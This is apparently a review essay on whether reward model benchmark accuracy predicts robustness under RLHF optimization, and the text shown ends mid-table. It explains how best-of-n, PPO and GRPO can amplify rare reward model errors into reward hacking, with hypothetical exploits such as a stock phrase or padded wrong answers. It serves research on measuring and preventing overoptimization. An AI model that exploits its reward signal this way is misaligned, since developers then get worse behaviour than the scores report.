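# Does reward model benchmark accuracy predict robustness under policy optimization?

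## What reward model benchmarks measure and what policy optimization does

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the score as the reward when they train the language model or pick among its outputs. The language model being trained or sampled from is called the policy. Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A full training run is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with labels showing which response is better. During training, however, the policy's responses shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses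 it scores highly by mistake. How well a benchmark score predicts the results of training is an open question, and the answer depends on which result one wants to predict.

### Scalar reward models, generative judges and verifiers

Developers build the standard reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma.

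The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them, and a single score is meaningful only relative to another.

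A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment, from which developers must extract a score. *RMGAP* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The judge can rate a response from 1 to 10, with a default of 5 if three attempts produce no readable number. It can also rank four responses, which then receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Developers can also ask the judge whether a response is good and use the log-probability of the answer "YES" as the score. Some judges score each response alone, while others see the candidates side by side and pick a winner.

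Verifiers compare the policy's answer with a known correct answer. A rule-based verifier gives a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, and it needs no preference data. This suits mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For subjects whose reference answers have less structure, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a language model as the verifier and takes its confidence that the answers match as the reward. Like a reward model, this verifier is learned, so it can make the kinds of errors learned models make.

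### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the better response higher than any worse one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second response is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", which makes it wrong. The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model, gave the correct response 4.48, the second 4.47 and the third 4.66.

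The correct response scores 0.01 higher than the second response and 0.18 lower than the third, so the reward model gets one of two comparisons right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.01 gives only a 50.2% probability that the correct response is better, but it counts the same as a confident correct judgement. All errors also count equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for this, because some wrong rankings do far more harm in training than others and a few even help.

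Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented RewardBench as the first general benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. Older preference test sets also count toward the overall score, at half weight. Random guessing would score 50%. Many of the chat pairs compare a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, and the coding pairs compare correct code with buggy code.

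Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench because a reward model can judge strong-against-weak pairs correctly just by recognizing the stronger model's style. For most of the benchmark's roughly 1,300 items, they had GPT-4o write both responses, with an error in one. They also produced each response in three styles (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing.

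Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that errors planted by a benchmark's builders differ from the errors a policy makes in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all sampled from a single model. They left out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. Pairwise accuracy again has a 50% baseline, but PPE also records how often the response the reward model scores highest is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32.

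*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one correct response among three wrong ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in reward models' training data. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. In one domain, Ties, several answers are equally good, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers over others. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand because automatic answer extraction is brittle. Rule-based verifiers have the same weakness when they supply the reward in training.

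All four benchmarks test the reward model on responses from language models that were not optimized against it. PPE comes closest to optimization because it uses the reward model to select from 32 samples.

### What optimization does to the policy

Any method that raises the reward moves the policy away from its starting point, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far. To compute it, one samples responses from the optimized policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and 1 nat if every response the optimized policy produces has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was.

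Best-of-n is the simplest method and involves no training: the policy produces n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence has a short derivation. Order all possible responses by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random response is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n responses then has the density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, and since the average of log u is −1/n, the result is

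KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. For n = 1024, it gives 6.931 − 0.999, or about 5.93 nats, so taking 64 times as many samples adds only about 4 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had assumed it was exact. If a policy has only two possible responses, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice, as with long free-form answers.

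PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The update makes the response more probable if it scored above that estimate and less probable if it scored below. PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and this penalty grows as the policy departs from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it as the standard guard against overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls.

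DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which doesn't use a value function. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in DeepSeekMath's runs, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier accepts two responses out of eight, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. DeepSeekMath includes the KL penalty in the training loss, but some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out.

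In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model's misjudgement would count as one wrong comparison on a benchmark, but it could push a policy in the wrong direction. If a policy had written those three responses as one group, this arithmetic would give the correct answer an advantage of about −0.65, the short wrong answer −0.76 and the long wrong answer +1.41. The update would make the correct answer less likely and the long wrong answer more likely, and the next group would then probably contain more padded wrong answers.

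### The rise and fall of gold reward

By 2022 researchers had often seen a policy get worse after too much training against a reward model. Nobody had measured the effect carefully, because each measurement required many new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy reward. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both rewards.

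The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward held up better under optimization.

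PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

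"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested whether two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found only weak evidence that they would. This hypothesis is close to the assumption behind benchmarks, but held-out loss differs from accuracy because it takes margins into account, and the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, which is seldom true of a public benchmark. The proxy reward models also came from one model family and were trained on labels from one gold model, so they may have differed from each other less than released reward models do.

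A follow-up with newer models supports some of the earlier findings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Their theory implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. They tested selection and reweighting of fixed samples, not policy training.

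### Three outcomes a benchmark might predict

A benchmark score might predict how good the policy is at the end of training, how fast it improves, or how large a gap opens between proxy and gold reward. Two training runs can match on one of these outcomes and differ on the others. Suppose both runs start from the same policy and raise the gold reward by 0.5, but the proxy reward rises by 0.6 in one and by 2.0 in the other. The final policies are equally good by gold reward, but the second reward model overestimates the improvement by 1.5, which is good reason to worry about further optimization against it. One run might also have taken ten times as many steps as the other.

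Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold reward as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the reward model, but a gap can open without the gold reward falling. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gap then keeps widening as optimization continues, even though the policy is improving. The gold reward falls only if the reward model has a worse flaw than independent noise, such as a learned preference for long answers when the policy's answers have grown longer than any in the reward model's training data.

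Most studies measure final policy quality, but robustness concerns the gap between proxy reward and actual quality, and how that gap changes as optimization continues. Frick and colleagues call good performance after RLHF the "ultimate test" of a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" to mean the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's quality, which again concerns final quality. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which is sensible when the goal is a good policy but hides any later decline. The proxy reward alone would not reveal a decline either. In *R-Align* (2026), reward rose steadily under two generative judges with similar benchmark scores, while the policy trained against one of them collapsed.

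Measuring the gap takes more work because researchers need a gold measurement at many points in training and have to put both rewards on a common scale, as Gao and colleagues did by setting the starting policy's average to zero and rescaling the scores. PPE's curves over 1 to 32 candidates take less work to produce but show only part of the problem. On its coding test, the answers that many reward models scored highest were correct less often as candidates were added. But 32 candidates correspond to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats, a quarter of the range Gao and colleagues covered for best-of-n.

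## How a small ranking error can become a large loss

### When accuracy would be enough

In one simple case, accuracy would be all a developer needs to know. Suppose that a reward model's score equals the gold reward plus random noise, that the noise has nothing to do with the quality of the response, and that both follow normal distributions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out what optimization does under these assumptions. Let σr² be the variance of the gold reward among the policy's responses and σ² the variance of the noise. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is real is then

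d = σr² / (σr² + σ²)

(Here d is this share, whereas in Gao and colleagues' formulas it was the square root of the KL divergence.) A response with a very high score is usually both good and lucky, and the two variances determine how much of the score comes from quality and how much from luck.

Wen and colleagues connect d to accuracy through an integral, which they solve numerically, but an exact formula also exists. Take two random responses. The difference between their gold rewards and the difference between their proxy rewards both follow normal distributions, and the correlation between the two differences is √d. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the differences have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation √d behave like the projections of one random point in a plane onto two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = √d. The point is equally likely to lie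 in any direction from the centre. The projections have opposite signs only if it lies in one of two wedges, each of angle θ, so the chance of an error is 2θ/2π, and

accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of proxy gain that is real (d) | Gold gain relative to a perfect reward model (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
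| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column compares reward models under best-of-n with the same n. With 16 candidates, a perfect reward model raises the gold reward by 1.77 standard deviations and a 75% accurate one raises it by 1.25. With 1,000 candidates, the gains are 3.24 and 2.29. In this setup, the gold reward never falls, however strong the optimization, and a more accurate reward model gives both a better policy and a smaller gap relative to the gain. Only the speed of training also depends on the variance of the rewards.

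Even here, one can't calculate d from a published benchmark score, because the formula assumes pairs drawn at random from the policy. The reward model that gets 75% of random pairs right would get 98% right if the better response in each pair were three standard deviations better than the other, and 64% if it were half a standard deviation better. Noisy reward models therefore score high on a benchmark that pairs responses from strong models with responses from weak ones. The benchmark would still rank the reward models correctly, since the less noisy of two reward models has the higher expected accuracy on any set of pairs.

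The model's main weakness is its assumption about the noise. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues found that some reward models deviated from the predicted curve, and they suspect that those reward models make a different kind of error from the one assumed.

### A rare exploit

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly but has one exploit, such as a stock phrase that makes it score any response containing the phrase above every ordinary response. Responses with the phrase have a gold reward three standard deviations below the average, and the starting policy produces them 0.1% of the time.

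If a benchmark's builders sampled pairs of responses from this policy, about 0.2% of the pairs would contain the exploit. The reward model ranks all the other pairs correctly, so it would score 99.8%. If it ranked only 80% of the other pairs correctly, it would score 79.84%. On a benchmark with 2,985 pairs, the size of the first RewardBench, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so nobody would notice the 0.16-point drop.

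Under best-of-n, the exploit wins whenever it is among the candidates. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Prompts where the exploit appears | Gold reward, 99.8% accurate with exploit | Gold reward, 75% accurate with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 | 2.29 |

With up to 100 candidates, the more accurate reward model is the better choice. With 1,000, it selects responses worse than the starting policy's, while the responses selected by the 75% accurate model keep improving. In a test with 32 candidates per prompt, the most that PPE uses, the exploit would appear for only 3% of prompts.

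Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can do more damage. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π0:

π(response) is proportional to π0(response) · exp(reward/β)

This β, which the survey writes as τ, is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. If the exploit outscores every ordinary response by 10β, the formula multiplies its odds by at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An exploit that made up 0.1% of the outputs would then make up about 96%. The resulting policy is about 6.4 nats from the starting policy, only slightly further than best-of-1000.

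An exploit that is rare before optimization can still become common after it. An exploit with starting probability p makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs once its reward lead reaches about β·log(1/p). That lead is 6.9β for an exploit that starts as one output in a thousand, and only 13.8β for one in a million.

The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, but training may never reach it, because a policy learns only from responses it samples. With GRPO and groups of 64, an exploit with probability 0.1% would appear in about 6% of groups. If the other 63 responses had nearly equal scores, its advantage would be close to 8, so the policy would learn it quickly. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would probably not appear early in training. It could appear later if updates that reinforced other features of responses also made it more likely.

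### Why a fixed test set misses exploits

Benchmark accuracy averages over the responses collected for the benchmark, while the loss from optimization averages over the responses the optimized policy produces. In the illustration, optimization made one kind of output more than 900 times as common, so errors on that output got more than 900 times as much weight in the loss. Any average over the original responses still gives those errors their original weight.

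Enlarging the test set is a slow way to rule out rare exploits. If a tester checks n sampled responses and finds no exploit, the true exploit rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million responses. This calculation also assumes that the responses come from the policy the developer plans to train. Most benchmarks store responses from other language models, which may never produce the exploit.

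Accuracy also doesn't reflect where in the ranking an error falls. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that maximizing the proxy reward can lead to reward hacking if the proxy scores a bad output above the response with the highest gold reward. A bad output that outscores many mediocre responses but stays below the best one could lower accuracy just as much, yet a policy that fully maximized the proxy reward would still stop producing it.

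### What a small average error guarantees

Measuring the size of errors, and not just their number, isn't enough to avoid the problem, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They sample responses to a prompt from the starting policy and measure the average squared difference between proxy and gold reward, ε². They then ask how large the regret can be, where regret is the gap in gold reward between a good comparison policy's responses and the chosen ones.

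For best-of-n, they show that even when ε is small, regret can be at least of the order of √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, which grows with the number of candidates, n. The rare exploit illustrates why. Suppose a response has probability 1/n and the reward model overrates it by √n·ε. It adds only (1/n)·n·ε² = ε² to the average squared error, but best-of-n will draw it for about 63% of prompts and lose up to √n·ε each time. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an exploit with probability 0.1% and the largest possible error gives ε² = 0.001. √(n·ε²) is then 0.13 for 16 candidates and 1, the whole scale, for 1,000.

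Too few candidates also cause regret, because there may be no good one among them. Huang and colleagues' upper bound therefore has two parts, one that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and one that grows as √(n·ε²). The value of n that balances them depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know and that differ between prompts. Even at the best n, the regret can be of the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves regret of the order of ε. If ε² = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.1 and ε is about 0.03.

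No method can do better than that in every case. The limit depends on coverage, C, which measures how much more likely the comparison policy's responses are under that policy than under the starting policy. Huang and colleagues prove that every method, however much computation it uses, has a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²) in some cases. When good responses are rare under the starting policy, errors on them hardly affect ε, and no algorithm can tell a rare good response from a rare overrated one by its score.

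Huang and colleagues stop the regret from growing with n by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the changes in relative probability and so penalizes large changes heavily. The optimal policy then multiplies a response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. In the illustration above, an exploit with a lead of 10β would make up about 1% of outputs instead of 96%, and it would need a lead of about 500β to make up half. β doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under the two penalties, but as the exploit gets rarer, the lead it needs to make up half of outputs grows with 1/p under the chi-squared penalty and only with log(1/p) under the KL penalty.

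Huang and colleagues prove that their method, which samples from this policy without any training, reaches the best possible regret up to a constant factor if β is well chosen. They cite earlier work showing that, in some cases, no choice of β lets the KL penalty do the same. For any fixed β, the guarantee for their method also holds as long as the number of candidates is large enough.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the regret of best-of-n that stays finite as n grows, but the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. A developer can estimate the average error from a sample, but the largest error may be on a response that no sample contains.

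### Errors with heavy tails

In the illustration, the exploit had to lead by several multiples of β to overcome the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models whose errors have no upper limit. The outcome then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The normal distribution has a light tail.

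Suppose the error has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises average proxy reward by more than 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces responses with errors above a million, one time in a million, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is less than 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), each of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat, because such large errors are much rarer.

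Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet their gold reward is no better than the starting policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty can't exclude these policies because their divergence is so small. The reward model's errors would also barely lower its accuracy on sampled pairs, because the responses involved are one in a billion.

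They also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the gold reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. The Gaussian model is a special case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the difference between goal and measure determines which form occurs.

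Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores responses exactly right if they are more than one standard deviation from the average. It adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of the rest. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go mostly to middling responses, because only their scores include noise. The average quality works out at 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward above 1, and 0.34 among those above 3, so a developer who raised the threshold from 1 to 3 would get worse responses on average.

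### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the first two cover most of the cases above.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy reward selects for noise along with quality, as in the Gaussian model. It affects every imperfect measure. Normal noise makes the gain in quality smaller than the proxy reward indicates, and heavy-tailed noise can remove the gain altogether.

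Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen because the measure is a simplification that works only on ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes at the extremes. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind mainly explain why the gold reward fell in their experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. In practice, this category includes rare exploits, which the starting policy can produce, but so seldom that neither the reward model's training data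 nor a benchmark is likely to include them.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a feature that was only correlated with quality. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

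A benchmark that tests ordinary responses can estimate the amount of ordinary noise in a reward model's scores, but it can't show how the model scores responses unlike any in the benchmark.

### Are such cases typical?

Each negative theorem above shows that a bad case exists for a given average error or tail. The theorems don't show that training on human preferences produces such reward models, or that PPO would find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence than find the nearly invisible policies of their theorem. They also point out that a reward with an upper limit rules those policies out.

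They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, while the result for Starling was ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. That policy would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, too little to justify so much divergence.

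This is fair evidence against the most extreme case, at least for these two models, but weaker evidence against rare exploits in general. A sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss anything much rarer than one in 10,000. The search also produced token sequences that no language model would write, whereas a policy in training samples fluent text. If reward models have light tails, Kwa and colleagues also have to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Their best guess is that error and quality aren't independent.

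Huang and colleagues' results were also mixed. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and used four reward models to select from 8,192 candidate answers. With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unoptimized policy. With the two largest, it raised accuracy by 12% and 13%, about as much as the chi-squared method did. The predicted damage therefore appeared with a weak reward model but not with stronger ones, even with more candidates than most developers would use. Huang and colleagues caution that they scored only final answers as right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts that best-of-n does well. They expect that a finer measure, such as the correctness of a whole proof, might show a larger difference between the methods.

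To find out how common the bad cases are, researchers would need to take reward models with the same benchmark accuracy, optimize the same policy against each with the same method, and measure the gold reward at several points during optimization. If the gold reward curves were similar, rare exploits would matter little in practice. If some curves fell while others kept rising, the reward models would differ in an important way that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. The researchers could then look for outputs of the optimized policies that the reward model scores far above their gold reward, and check how often the initial policy produced similar ones.

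Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, ran a comparison of this type on a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, using 64 prompts with 100 possible answers each. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer to each prompt. They varied only how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The verifier therefore made the same number of errors in every condition, and a benchmark that tested it on all the possible answers would have given it the same score each time.

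A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't score a wrong answer above a right one, so the exploit from the earlier illustration can't arise. The formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty makes every accepted answer to a prompt more likely by the same factor, so the share of wrong answers among them doesn't change. Actual training departed from this because prompts share the model's parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update also makes that answer more likely on other prompts. Updates on prompts where the verifier rejects that answer make it less likely.

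Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of the accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, this share fell to 2.5%, and the policy's true accuracy reached 97%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 prompts, the share averaged 16% and true accuracy averaged 84%. Across those ten runs, the share ranged from 2% to 56%, and in half of them it ended below where it started. At the next higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer across prompts made almost no difference.

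In a toy multiplication task, two verifiers with equal error rates led to very different policies without any rare or extreme outputs, partly because of the answers the starting policy already tended to give. When Li and colleagues repaired the verifier in two ways that removed equally many errors, the resulting policies differed in true accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. They advise developers to first fix the wrong answers that the policy already tends to give on many prompts. A toy task can't show how often such differences arise with large language models.

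## Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

A reward model that makes no ranking errors can still produce a poor policy if its scores barely separate the responses the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. Slow learning is one possible explanation for earlier experiments in which moderately accurate reward models sometimes trained better policies than highly accurate ones.

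### Accuracy and reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to a single prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy generates each response.

In this hypothetical example, a prompt has four possible responses, and reward models A and B both rank them correctly.

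| Response | Score from A | Score from B | Probability under policy 1 | Probability under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 40% |
| Second | 0.30 | −0.88 | 33% | 20% |
| Third | −0.30 | −0.89 | 33% | 20% |
| Worst | −0.90 | −0.90 | 33% | 20% |

Both reward models rank all six pairs correctly, so a benchmark would give them the same score. Under policy 1, the reward variance is 0.25 with A but only 0.03 with B, because B scores only one response very differently from the rest, and this policy almost never writes that response. Under policy 2, the reward variance is 0.49 with A and 0.77 with B.

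The two models' scores have the same range here. Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

### How low variance slows training

A policy gradient update changes each response's probability according to its advantage, here its reward minus the policy's average, so nearly equal scores hardly move the policy. Earlier work had already shown that the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues had to rule out a quick recovery, and they did so by proving that the higher derivatives shrink too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is therefore at least

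C · V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for gains in gold reward as well as proxy reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. In the example, policy 1 has about eight times less variance with B than with A, which doubles the minimum. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, since the bound only says how slow training must be at best.

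Razin and colleagues then show that a policy can take arbitrarily longer to improve with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets almost every pair wrong. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate model whose scores all lie between 0 and 1/T, where T can be as large as one likes. The time to reach a given gold reward grows in proportion to T. Their inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and ranks all the others in reverse. If there are 100 possible responses, it gets at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%. Yet if the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy reaches the target in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response. For a real language model, p would be tiny for any particular long response, so the guaranteed time could still be very long.

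The general version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues take two good responses and two reward models, each of which gives a score of 1 to a different one of these responses and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes the first response and hardly ever the second learns quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. For a policy with the opposite habits, the order reverses, even if both policies start with the same average gold reward. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't capture this dependence or the effect that Malik and colleagues found when the policy and reward model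 come from the same model lineage.

None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

The proofs simplify training in several ways. The bound on training time covers any language model that writes one token at a time, but the two comparisons between reward models assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, so learning about one prompt has no effect on another. All the results also assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. In practice, developers estimate gradients from a few samples, and both GRPO's normalization and optimizers such as Adam partly cancel out the gradient's size. Low reward variance can still hurt such training because noise may outweigh the small differences in reward. Multiplying the rewards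 would also amplify the noise. When Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, their results followed the same pattern.

### Experiments with a known gold reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as the gold reward. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they first fine-tuned on example answers. They took about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and used 80% to train reward models and the rest to train policies.

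The experiment used six reward models. Five differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback's stored responses. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the policy's training prompts, which didn't change how it ranked the responses to any prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
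|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
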